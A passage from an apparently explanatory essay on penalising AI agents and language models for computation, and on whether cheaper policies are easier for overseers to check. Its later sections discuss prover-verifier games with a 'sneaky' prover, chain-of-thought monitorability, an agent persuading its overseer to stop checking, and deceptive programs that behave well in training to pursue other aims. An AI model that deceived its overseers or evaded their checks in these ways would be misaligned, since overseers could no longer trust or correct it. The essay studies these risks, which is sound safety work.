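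The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the network's halting times with a geometric distribution, in which the chance of halting is the same number g at every step. This looks like a target for the amount of computation, but it contains a price too. Writing out the divergence gives

KL = (expected steps − 1) × ln(1/(1 − g)) + ln(1/g) − H

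where H is the entropy of the halting times, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The network therefore pays for each expected step and earns a bonus for varying when it stops. At g = 0.2, each expected step adds 0.22β to the loss. A network that always stopped after one step would still pay 1.61β, while one that halted at random after five steps on average would pay nothing. Unlike U − λC, this objective does not favour the least possible computation when performance is equal.

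The bonus is meant to make the network explore different halting times, but it may not be enough. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), networks learned to add binary numbers by applying the same layers repeatedly. When they were trained with a loss like PonderNet's, their halting times often ended up hardly varying, even after the experimenters added a further entropy bonus. One possible reason is that a halting time with a slightly higher probability gets more weight in training, so the network improves most at that time and halts there more often, which increases its weight again. Networks that learned when to stop by reinforcement learning were more stable.

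Graves's network uses the same weights for every update, so a higher τ changes how many times it applies them but not the length of the stored program. This is like learning to leave the loop earlier in the primality example.

### Atari agents that pay for each decision

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised agents for making decisions in 46 Atari video games. They started from DQN (Deep Q-Network), an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring, given what is on the screen. The games run at 60 frames a second and DQN picks an action every 5 frames, so it makes 12 decisions a second whatever is happening in the game.

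Their agent, Compute DQN, picks an action and also how long to hold it: 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. It can therefore decide as rarely as 1.5 times a second. Each decision costs c, because it sets off all the agent's processing, including learning, while holding an action is free. For an action held for d periods of 5 frames, the agent learns the value

(r₁ − c) + γr₂ + ... + γ^(d−1) r_d + γ^d × (value of the best next choice)

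Here r₁ to r_d are the rewards in each period, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Longer actions become more valuable if they avoid the penalty for a decision without losing points. The agent has no separate module for deciding when to think.

Orenstein and colleagues set c separately for each game, at the average reward that a fully trained DQN earns per decision. If DQN earns 20 points in 1,000 decisions, c is 0.02, and subtracting c for each decision leaves DQN with a net reward of zero. An agent that earned the same 20 points with 300 decisions would have a net reward of 14.

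Compute DQN made 3.6 decisions a second on average, less than a third of DQN's rate, and scored higher than DQN in 75 per cent of the games. It averaged 233 per cent on a scale where 100 per cent is human performance, while DQN averaged 189 per cent. The largest improvement was 487 per cent, in Amidar, and the largest loss was 30 per cent, in Demon Attack. Orenstein and colleagues left out three more games because DQN scored too low in them for a meaningful comparison. Compute DQN did better in two of those and worse in the third, Private Eye.

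Compute DQN may have scored more than DQN, despite losing reward for each decision, because it saw more play. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, but Compute DQN's were spread over between 262 million and 1.34 billion frames per game, compared with 200 million for DQN. Orenstein and colleagues doubt this explanation, since the games where Compute DQN saved the most decisions were not generally those where its score improved most. They also trained a DQN that always made 4 decisions a second. It averaged 202 per cent of human performance, against 225 for Compute DQN on the same 44 games, and Compute DQN scored higher in 61 per cent of them. Deciding less often seems to account for part of the gain, and choosing when to decide for the rest. With Rainbow, a stronger algorithm than DQN, the penalised version made about 2 decisions a second and scored higher than the unpenalised one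 in 57 per cent of games.

The average saving is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that chose among the four durations at random would hold each action for 18.75 frames on average and make 3.2 decisions a second. Orenstein and colleagues provided better evidence that agents respond to the penalty by training them on Pong, Breakout and Asterix with penalties of 0.1c, 0.2c, c, 5c and 10c. The decision rate fell steadily as the penalty rose, and approached DQN's 12 a second as the penalty approached zero. When the penalty was high, the agents gave up points in Breakout and Asterix to make fewer decisions, but Pong scores hardly changed even at very low decision rates.

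At 10c the charge can exceed anything the agent could earn. In the example above, an agent that held every action for the full 40 frames would make 125 decisions and lose 25 points, more than the 20 points DQN earns. An agent facing this charge might do best by ending the game quickly.

The agents also learned to make decisions more often when those decisions mattered more. In Pong, the decision rate usually rose just before the ball reached the agent's paddle and fell after the paddle hit it. In Breakout, the rate rose when the ball sped up or the paddle shrank, and fell while the ball was bouncing behind the wall. This behaviour roughly follows the theory of stopping, although the agents never explicitly calculated the value of a computation.

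The stage of training at which the agents reduced their decisions differed between games. In Pong, the agent first learned to play well and then made fewer decisions. In Breakout and Asterix, it sharply reduced its decisions at the start, when they brought little reward, and made more again as its play improved. A designer who checked the agent early in training could mistake the low decision rate for efficiency, when the agent had not yet learned to make decisions that gained more reward than the computation penalty took away.

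Compute DQN's policy is arguably more complicated than DQN's. It has four times as many options to evaluate, and it has to choose when to look at the screen again as well as what to do. The cost c applies to the number of decisions, so nothing in the objective favours a smaller network or a shorter rule.

### Charging a language model for its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) they write takes computation, so a designer can penalise computation by penalising length. In the usual training, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and correct answers earn a reward. A correct answer then earns the same reward whether the model wrote 50 tokens or 2,000 (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*).

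One of the rewards that they test adds a bonus for brevity to correct answers only:

r = s + 0.3 × s × (1 − ℓ/8,192)

Here s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, with a maximum of 8,192. (All the rewards in their study also include a fixed amount for correct formatting, which does not affect the comparison.) A correct answer after 500 tokens earns

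1 + 0.3 × (1 − 500/8,192) = 1.282

and a correct answer after 6,000 tokens earns

1 + 0.3 × (1 − 6,000/8,192) = 1.080

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, whatever its length. For correct answers, the reward is U − λC, with λ about 0.037 per thousand tokens.

The model is penalised for computation only when its answer is right, so the expected penalty depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose it can reason for either 500 or 6,000 tokens. The longer reasoning has the higher expected reward if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.282/1.080, or about 1.19. If the short answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the long one has to be right about 95 per cent of the time. If the short answer is right 10 per cent of the time, just under 12 per cent is enough. On hard problems, a small gain in accuracy is therefore enough to justify long reasoning.

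### How a small price can lead to collapse

This calculation describes what the reward favours, but the training algorithm may respond to that reward differently. Lee and colleagues use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm that generates a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

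Suppose a group consists of two correct answers, one with 500 tokens and one with 6,000. After the division, their scores are +1 and −1. If the answers have 500 and 520 tokens instead, their rewards are 1.2817 and 1.2810, but their scores are still +1 and −1. Replacing 0.3 in the formula with 0.003 would not change the scores either. So when every answer in a group is correct, training favours shorter answers just as strongly whatever the weight on length, and this pressure does not weaken as the answers get shorter.

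Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps. Before training, it solved 88.8 per cent of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 test, using an average of 5,553 tokens. They trained it twice with the correct-only reward above, from different random starting points. One run ended at 84.4 per cent with an average of 2,255 tokens. The other fell to 80.6 per cent by step 600 and ended at 59.6 per cent with an average of 591 tokens. Lee and colleagues call this a collapse, meaning that the model's reasoning becomes too short to solve the problems.

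In the run that did not collapse, the charge did fairly little harm on MATH-500 but much more on harder tests. The run's score fell from 55.3 to 33.2 per cent on a set of olympiad problems, and from 30 to 10 per cent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), or from 9 of the 30 problems to 3.

Lee and colleagues argue that penalising the length of wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable. In the clearest example, the reward subtracts 0.3ℓ/8,192 for every answer, right or wrong, and the model ended at 68 per cent and 561 tokens. They also varied the weight of a length term for wrong answers, and every run with it collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01.

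Their explanation has several problems. As printed, the formula for the runs with different weights subtracts most from short wrong answers, but they assume it subtracts most from long ones. The run with the largest weight collapsed last, as one would expect from the printed formula, though with one run per weight this could be chance. The model also collapsed with another reward in their comparison, which gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of its length. They also say the scores after division grow without limit as lengths become similar, but a score in a group of 16 can never be much above 4 if the standard deviation comes from the same group. A push for brevity that never weakens would be enough to explain the collapse, however the reward treats wrong answers.

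The proposed remedy, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), starts with a brevity bonus of at most 0.02 for correct answers. The bonus grows in steps of 2 per cent while accuracy holds up, and shrinks in steps of 5 per cent when accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more. ACOER also measures length against the recent average for correct answers instead of a fixed maximum. The trained model scored 88.4 per cent on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a reduction of 62 per cent. Training for accuracy alone reduced tokens by 26 per cent, so the brevity bonus accounts for only part of ACOER's reduction.

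ACOER cut tokens by 79 per cent on the easiest problems in MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy. On the hardest, it cut them by 53 per cent, and accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent.

### Limits and adjustable prices

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a fixed length limit instead of a penalty that grows with length. An answer longer than 4,000 tokens gets no reward, and an answer within the limit gets no extra reward for being shorter. They attribute the accuracy losses in earlier studies mainly to the training algorithm. For nearly half of the problems at the start of training, for example, all 16 of the model's answers got no reward, mostly because they were too long, so the model could learn nothing from those problems.

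They divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of problems instead of a single group. A batch contains both right and wrong answers, so its standard deviation is large, and a difference of 20 tokens would have little effect under a reward that penalises length. They also let training reinforce unlikely words more strongly, so that the model keeps trying different lines of reasoning, and they discard problems on which the model's answers all get full reward or all get none. Without this last change, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the reward gave no credit for going below 4,000. With it, length fell at first and then rose again as the model learned to use its budget.

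This training cut the average length of answers by 77 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters and by 69 per cent for one with 7 billion. Accuracy rose for both models on all five mathematics tests. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.4 to 63.5 per cent. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down by 30 per cent, to the original model. This reduced the token saving from about 55 to 46 per cent.

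Shorter answers do not always mean less computation overall. The shortened 7-billion-parameter model can write 256 answers to an AIME problem in 85 seconds, less time than the original takes to write one. At least one of the 256 is right for 83.3 per cent of the problems. The original needs 16 answers and 221 seconds to match that. But at their average lengths, the 256 short answers come to about 827,000 tokens and the 16 long ones to about 212,000. The shortened model takes less time but uses nearly four times as many tokens, so which model looks more efficient would depend on whether the objective charges for time or tokens.

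Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, charge only for length above a target, and adjust the price during training. The reward is

r = ±1 − λ × max(0, ℓ/target − 1)

with a minimum of −1. The first term is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ at its starting value of 0.1, a correct answer earns 1 after 3,000 tokens and 0.8 after 12,000. A wrong answer already has the minimum reward, so the charge cannot lower it further, and in practice LEASH also charges only for correct answers. After each training step, λ goes up if the average answer was over the target and down if it was under.

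With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut token use by 63 per cent with slightly better accuracy. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model lost 1 percentage point of accuracy at a target of 12,000 tokens and 5.5 points at 8,000. At the lower target, adjusting λ gave almost the same result as fixing it at 0.2.

| Method and model | Average tokens, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
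|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, ACOER, 1.7B | 5,553 → 2,134 | 88.8% → 88.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, limit 4,000, 1.5B | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7% → 56.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, limit 4,000, 7B | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, limit 6,000, 8B | 5,996 → 2,735 | 73.4% → 73.4% |
| Li and colleagues, target 4,000, 1.5B | 15,727 → 5,873 | 33.1% → 33.9% |
| Li and colleagues, target 12,000, 4B | 19,553 → 14,428 | 75.5% → 74.6% |
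| Li and colleagues, target 8,000, 4B | 19,553 → 12,042 | 75.5% → 70.1% |

The three groups used different tests, so only the changes within each row are comparable. All the models are small by current standards, and Lee and colleagues say their results may not carry over to larger models.

### Measuring wasted effort

Token counts do not reveal how much of the original reasoning was unnecessary. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, measure waste by comparing an agent's cost with the lowest cost at which the task can be done reliably:

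redundancy = (actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

A score of 0 means no waste, and a score of 4 means the agent's cost was five times what it needed to be. Cost is a weighted sum of time, tokens, uses of software tools and files read in full. The measure covers only successful runs, since otherwise an agent could get a low score by giving up early.

Yin and Feng built a simulator with 121 software edits for which they know the minimum work required. They compared hand-written policies, so no agent was trained or penalised for computation. One policy reads every file before making an edit. Another, called E3 (Estimate, Execute, Expand), estimates how large the task is, tries the smallest plan that might work, and widens its search only if a check fails. Both completed every task, but redundancy averaged 12.9 for the policy that reads everything and 0.55 for E3. A third policy, which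 searches for the relevant files and reads only those, averaged 1.21.

Reading everything was most wasteful on the simplest edits, with a redundancy of 22.1 compared with 5.4 on the hardest. Yin and Feng acknowledge that this difference is partly arithmetic, because reading everything takes about the same amount of computation on every task, while the minimum needed rises with difficulty. When E3 could not widen its search, it used even less computation but completed only 85 per cent of the tasks.

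In a further experiment, GPT-4o, a real language model, attempted five edits to an open-source library, three times each under each set of instructions. The differences were much smaller than in the earlier experiment. Instructions based on E3 used 18 per cent fewer tokens than instructions to read everything first, and 4 per cent fewer than a plain instruction to alternate between reasoning and acting. GPT-4o succeeded in all 15 runs with the plain instruction, 14 with E3 and 12 when told to read everything, though two of the failures came from the provider's usage limit. Even when told to read everything, it opened only one to four files.

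The minimum cost is hard to find outside a simulator. For example, nobody knows the fewest decisions that could win a game of Breakout. For a mathematics problem, an experimenter could generate many answers and use the shortest correct one as an estimate, but a lucky guess would make that estimate far too low.

### Fewer steps or a simpler policy

A policy that is efficient by this measure can still be complicated. The rule "read every file, then make the edit" takes one line to state and was by far the most wasteful in the simulator. E3 needs a way to estimate the size of a task, three levels of search and a check for when to move up a level.

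For the language models, the words in the reasoning give some indication of what changed. Liu and colleagues split the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to AIME problems into steps and counted words such as "Wait" and "But", which often mark a change of direction. Training cut the average number of steps from 461 to 118 and the number of these words from 207 to 51, so the number of these words per step fell only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.43.

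Li and colleagues report that words for rechecking fell from 9.4 to 3.7 per answer, and interpret this as less redundant reflection. But the answers also shrank from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens, so the frequency of these words stayed at just under 0.6 per thousand tokens. Words that mark planning fell from 1.8 to 1.5 per thousand. Word counts are a crude measure, but the models in both studies appear to do less reasoning, of much the same kind as before. The next section discusses whether the lost steps were useful for checking an answer.

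A more direct test would compare the models' final answers. If the original model and the shortened one give the same answer to almost every question, including the ones they get wrong, then the policy from questions to answers has stayed nearly the same, and a program that uses less computation now carries it out. Equal accuracy does not show this, because two models can each solve half of the problems in a test without solving the same half.

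An experimenter could test whether a policy has become simpler by training networks of increasing size to imitate the agent before and after the charge. The size of the smallest network that succeeds gives a rough upper limit on the policy's description length. For the Atari agents, the networks would have to predict which button the agent is pressing at each moment. DQN's choice depends mainly on the current screen. Compute DQN may be holding a button that it chose 30 frames earlier, so its imitator also has to remember that choice and how long it was meant to last. Compute DQN could therefore have the more complex policy by this test, even though it makes fewer decisions.

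## Whether cheap policies are easier to check

One reason to charge an agent for computation is the hope that this will make the agent easier to oversee. The argument is that a computation cost favours policies that use little computation, that such policies take few steps, and that a few steps are easier to verify than many. If all three claims were true, the agent would end up with a checkable policy, meaning one whose relevant properties an overseer can verify with far less work than it took to find the policy.

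As the primality programs showed, a policy that is cheap in memory may take many steps.

If a policy takes few steps, an overseer can easily check whether it really produced a certain output by running it again, which takes as many steps as the first run. But overseers usually want to know whether the output is right, or whether the policy will do well on other inputs, and the number of steps is weak evidence of either. For example, a program that outputs "composite" for every 3,000-bit number takes almost no time to run again, but to find out whether it is right about a particular number, the overseer has to do the primality test that the agent avoided.

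### A fast rule with hidden mistakes

A lookup table is fast but hard to check, because an overseer has to go through its entries one by one. A short, fast rule can also be hard to verify. Fermat proved that if n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. An agent could assume the converse and call an odd number n prime whenever the remainder is 1. For numbers below a million, this takes fewer than 40 multiplications, while trial division takes up to 499 divisions.

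The rule is wrong about 341, which is 11 × 31, and about 244 other composite numbers below a million. These mistakes affect roughly one odd number in 2,000, so an overseer who tested 1,000 odd numbers at random would have a 61 per cent chance of finding none. In the primality game, where a right answer earns 2 dollars and a wrong one loses 1,000, the mistakes cost the agent an average of 49 cents per number. If the rule saves more than 49 cents of computation per number, the agent will prefer it to an exact test.

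Rules that an agent learns from experience raise the same problem. The evidence that such a rule works comes from the deliberation that produced it, including the cases the agent tried and the alternatives it rejected. An agent that is charged for memory has a reason to discard this evidence, and charging it for execution gives it no reason to consult the evidence.

### Certificates for prime and composite numbers

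A slow policy can be easy to check if it produces a certificate, which is evidence that lets someone else confirm the answer with little work. There are several kinds of certificate for prime and composite numbers. The amounts of work below follow from standard number theory and are for 2,000-bit numbers, measured in multiplications (each including taking the remainder).

A factor is the obvious certificate that a number is composite, and an overseer can check it with a single division. Finding a factor may be impractical, because nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to factor a product of two 1,000-bit primes. But the agent can learn that a number is composite without factoring it. Fermat's theorem also holds for bases other than 2, so if n is prime and a is between 1 and n − 1, dividing a^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Any other remainder proves that n is composite. When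 n is 341, base 2 leaves a remainder of 1, but base 3 leaves 56, which proves that 341 is composite.

A base that shows that a number is composite in this way is called a witness. In Gary Miller and Michael Rabin's refined version of the test, at least three quarters of bases are witnesses for any odd composite number, so an agent that tries bases at random will soon find one. Each attempt takes about 3,000 multiplications, and the overseer needs about as many to repeat the successful attempt.

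Primes are harder to certify. A composite number has at most a 1 in 4^40 (about 10^24) chance of passing the Miller–Rabin test with 40 random bases, so an agent that runs those 40 tests can be almost certain of its answer. But an overseer who distrusts the agent can't rely on its list of bases, because the agent could have picked bases for which a composite number passes. The overseer has to choose new random bases and run all 40 tests again.

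In 1975, Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a certificate that anyone can check quickly. For a prime p, it consists of a base g and the prime factors of p − 1. The overseer confirms that g^(p−1) leaves 1 when divided by p, and that g^((p−1)/q) does not leave 1 for any prime factor q. For 1,031, the certificate could be g = 14 and 1,030 = 2 × 5 × 103. The overseer calculates four powers of 14:

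- 14^1030 leaves 1
- 14^515 leaves 1,030
- 14^206 leaves 264
- 14^10 leaves 320

Together these show that the powers of 14 leave 1,030 different remainders when divided by 1,031 before they repeat. The remainders include every number from 1 to 1,030, and none of them can share a factor with 1,031, so 1,031 is prime. Large factors of 1,030, such as 103, need their own certificates, but these are shorter. For a number as small as 1,031, dividing by the ten odd primes up to 31 is quicker, and Pratt's method only becomes useful for much larger numbers.

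| Claim and evidence | Finding the answer | Producing the evidence | Checking the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, with a witness | 3,000–4,000 | nothing extra | about 3,000 |
| Composite, with a factor | 3,000–4,000 | impractical if all factors are large | 1 |
| Prime, after 40 random tests | about 120,000 | nothing a sceptic can use | about 120,000 |
| Prime, with Pratt's certificate | about 120,000 | usually impractical | tens of thousands |

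Pratt's certificate is usually impractical to produce at this size because the agent has to factor p − 1. Later certificates based on elliptic curves avoid that problem, but they still take far more computation to produce than the 40 random tests. If the agent needs only some large prime, rather than having to test a given number, it can do much better by building p from smaller primes it has already certified, so that it knows the factors of p − 1 from the start.

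### Why an agent that pays per step leaves out the proof

Suppose finding the answer takes A steps and producing a proof takes P more. If the objective rewards only the answer, the agent gets U − λA without the proof and U − λ(A + P) with it, so it will leave out the proof for any λ > 0. Rubinstein's players discard their unused punishments for the same reason.

If the objective adds a bonus b for a proof that passes the overseer's check, the agent will produce one when

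b > λP

For example, if a proof takes 10 million steps and a million steps cost 1 cent, the bonus has to be more than 10 cents. But P varies from problem to problem, so with a fixed bonus the agent produces proofs only for the problems where that is easy. The remaining problems may be the ones the overseer most needs to check.

The overseer could instead refuse to pay for any answer without a proof. In the primality game, the agent could then no longer profit by saying "composite" to every long number, because it would need a witness each time. It would decline to answer whenever finding and proving the answer cost more than a dollar. The overseer would get fewer answers but could check all of them.

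### Paying for the truth instead of checking it

An overseer may not need a proof if it pays the agent in a way that makes the true answer the most profitable one. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) study a prover who wants to earn as much as possible and a verifier with little computing power. In their main example, the verifier wants to know how many of the 2^n assignments of true and false to n variables make a logical formula true. Counting them can take an enormous amount of work, but testing one assignment is easy.

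The prover reports a count y, which claims that a share q = y/2^n of the assignments make the formula true. The verifier then tests one random assignment and pays

2q − (q² + (1 − q)²) + 1 if the formula is true

2(1 − q) − (q² + (1 − q)²) + 1 if it is false

If the real share is p, the expected payment works out as

2 − 2p + 2p² − 2(q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is largest when q = p. If 6 of 8 assignments make the formula true, a prover who reports 6 expects a reward of 1.625, and one who reports 4 expects 1.5. The verifier never learns whether the count is right. Azar and Micali point out that the proof has length zero, because the prover sends only the answer.

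The scheme works if counting costs the prover nothing. Suppose instead that payments are in dollars, that half of the assignments make the formula true, and that the prover pays 0.005 cents for each assignment it tests. If it tests m random assignments and reports the share that make the formula true, its error lowers the expected payment by 1/(2m) dollars. The prover does best with m = 100, where it loses half a cent in expected payment and spends half a cent on computation. With 20 variables, testing every assignment would cost about $52 and raise the expected payment by only half a cent. A prover that pays for computation will therefore send an estimate, unless the verifier raises the payments enormously.

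Later work deals with some of these limits. *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) describes a scheme by Guo and colleagues for provers with limited computing power. The scheme covers functions that shallow circuits can compute, and the verifier does less work than reading the whole input would take. Inasawa and Yasunaga consider a verifier that may cheat to reduce the payment. An overseer who pays according to a random test has a motive to cheat in this way, for instance by misreporting the result.

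### Training models to write checkable solutions

For most tasks nobody has a formal certificate, so the overseer has to follow an explanation. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether training could make a language model's explanations easier to follow. They used models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems.

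In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually they were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, making nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

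Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then learned to convince the verifier, earning reward for correct solutions in its "helpful" role and for incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trained on these solutions too, so the tricks that had worked on earlier verifiers stopped working.

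Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. The main human study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

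The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give their accuracies as 60 and 80 per cent, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap a legibility tax. Their experiment covered one set of easy problems with known answers. The study of how well people spot the sneaky prover's mistakes was a pilot with 10 contractors and a flawed design.

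Neither model lost reward for length, so the results don't show what a computation cost would have done. It might have removed the repeated solutions. But Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the problem with sorting code that sacrifices legibility for brevity or speed, which a computation cost would encourage.

Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by training separate models for the two tasks. One model, the solver, learns only to find correct answers. Another, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them, without changing the answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver reached 57.0 per cent on a set of grade-school problems and the translator 56.9 per cent. A prover they trained in roughly the original way reached 22.3 per cent, though they note that it had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account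 for part of the difference. The translations became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

Translation also requires an additional model run for every answer. That run is the P in the earlier calculation, so an agent whose objective penalises computation would skip the translation unless the objective also rewarded it for being checkable. A good translation helps an overseer check the answer, but not how the solver arrived at it.

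### Pruning the self-checks

Language models that reason before answering often check their own work, and penalising length may remove these checks. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), short for Anchor-based Process Reward, penalises these checks deliberately. The anchor is the point in the reasoning where the model's final answer first appears, and everything after it counts as redundant.

Most of this redundant part is self-checking. Chang and colleagues distinguish between checking the steps on the way to an answer, which their method leaves alone, and rechecking an answer the model has already reached. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.78 per cent of cases. The redundant part made up 39.8 per cent of the reasoning when the answer was right and 42.5 per cent when it was wrong, so an overseer can't treat rechecking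 as a sign that the answer is correct.

A correct answer receives a reward of 1 − βL, where L is the number of tokens after the anchor, and a wrong answer receives 0. With β = 0.0002, the typical 1,400 redundant tokens reduce the reward from 1 to 0.72. On average across five mathematics tests, this training cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output length by 52.8 per cent and raised its accuracy from 44.7 to 52.0 per cent. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with a higher β cut output length by 56.7 per cent and raised accuracy from 55.2 to 61.6 per cent.

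Most of the improvement after training on two sets of competition problems could have come from finishing in time, so it does not show that self-checks make models less accurate. All answers had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the original models often reached it before they finished. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model ran out of space in 351 of 480 attempts, and in 11.4 per cent of those the right answer had already appeared in the reasoning. If the model had stopped there and given that answer, its accuracy would have risen by about 8 percentage points, compared with the actual gain of 9.8 points after training. The same estimate for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions gives 17.5 points, against an actual gain of 18.1.

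On MATH-500, where far fewer answers reached the limit, the estimated gain is 2 points, but accuracy fell from 85.1 to 84.7 per cent. Removing checks that would have caught mistakes may have caused a small loss, but the estimate is too rough to establish this.

Targeting the self-checks did not clearly work better than a simple length limit, either. In the same comparison, the DLER models, trained by Liu and colleagues with a fixed limit, were more accurate than the APR models at similar lengths. A penalty on every token can be more damaging. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under one such penalty, a small model's output shrank from 1,683 to 421 tokens and its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 81.2 to 76.1 per cent.

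### Whether shorter reasoning tells an overseer less

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether fewer steps help an overseer, in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly. One method imposed a fixed length limit, another gave a target length in the prompt, and a third rewarded answers for being shorter than the model's other answers to the same problem.

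To measure how much the reasoning reveals, they asked other language models to predict what the trained model would answer to a similar question. The predictors saw its answer to the original question, either with or without its reasoning. The score is

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 100 per cent would mean that the reasoning removed all the predictors' errors. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In one setting, the reasoning became about 70 per cent shorter and the score dropped from 38.4 to around 21 per cent. In another, the reasoning became 65 per cent shorter and the score rose from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent.

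Length was therefore a poor guide to how much the reasoning revealed. Changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in the model's consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). In one task, the models predicted from patient records who had diabetes. Before training, one model said yes to every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no to 99 per cent of the others. After training with a target length, it said yes in 91 per cent of its answers for diabetic glucose levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor. The model used fewer tokens, but its answers no longer followed a simple rule and were harder to predict.

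Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could detect when a hint, such as the user's opinion, had changed the answer. The monitor mostly could still do this after the training, probably because stating such an influence takes only a sentence. Detection sometimes got worse when the reasoning became far shorter. The size of the decline depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to its original length, not on its final length.

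### When cheap policies are also checkable

Cheap policies are easy to check when the agent is charged for whatever makes checking difficult. A charge for program length helps an overseer who checks a program by reading it, and a charge for running time helps one who runs it again. The trial-division loop is slower than the rule based on Fermat's theorem, but it is short, and anyone who reads it can see that it is correct because it tries every possible odd divisor. Cheap policies are also easy to check when finding the answer produces the evidence for it, such as a witness that a number is composite, because the agent then saves almost nothing by withholding that evidence.

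In other cases, the designer can include the overseer's work in the objective:

U − λC − μV

Here V is the computation the overseer needs for the check and μ is its price. Horvitz's inference-related losses allow for such a term. If a proof reduces the overseer's work from V₀ to V₁, the agent will produce it when

λP < μ(V₀ − V₁)

Suppose an agent needs 10 million steps to prove that a number is prime, and the proof reduces the overseer's work from 120,000 steps to 40,000. The proof is worth producing only if a step costs the overseer more than 125 times as much as it costs the agent. That is plausible if the overseer is a person, whose time is far more expensive than a processor's.

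However, an agent with this objective can also reduce V by persuading the overseer to stop checking too soon. The check therefore has to reject wrong answers however convincing they look. Arithmetic guarantees this for Pratt's certificate. The verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained became harder to fool, but only with the kinds of attack that the researchers tried.

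## Whether favouring fast programs selects against deceptive ones

Even a reliable check on an agent's answers does little against a program that answers correctly while people are checking it. Alignment writers call a program deceptive if it behaves well in training because that serves some other aim. For example, a program might do its task well so that its designers release it unchanged, after which it can pursue a goal they never intended. During training, its results look the same as those of an honest program, which simply does the task.

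An honest program may be faster than a deceptive one, because it only has to work out how to do the task, while the deceptive one also has to work out that doing the task serves its aim. Training that favours fast programs might therefore favour honest ones. In this argument, the selection process penalises computation, and the program's own aim may not include computing less.

### What the argument assumes

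The argument has four premises:

1. A deceptive program needs reasoning that an honest program can do without.
2. That reasoning takes extra time during training.
3. The training process can penalise the extra time.
4. The penalty outweighs whatever favours the deceptive program.

The argument needs the fourth premise because something may well favour the deceptive program, and the usual candidate is simplicity. Neural network training seems to favour programs with short descriptions, and a description of what the designers want may be long. A program with a very simple goal of its own doesn't have to store that description, because it can work out what the designers want from its surroundings. Evan Hubinger argues in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deception is the default outcome of training. Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), objects that such discussions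 are often vague about what simplicity means and how training selects for it.

A program could also become deceptive for reasons unrelated to simplicity. It might pick up a wrong goal early in training, before it has learned that it is being trained, and later behave well to protect that goal. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* sets this aside, because a preference for fast programs helps only if training reaches the faster program. If early accidents were the only source of deception, designers could focus on early training, before the program has learned enough to deceive anyone.

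### Three programs compared

The post compares three programs, each of which searches for a good action. In simplified form they are:

```
honest(task):
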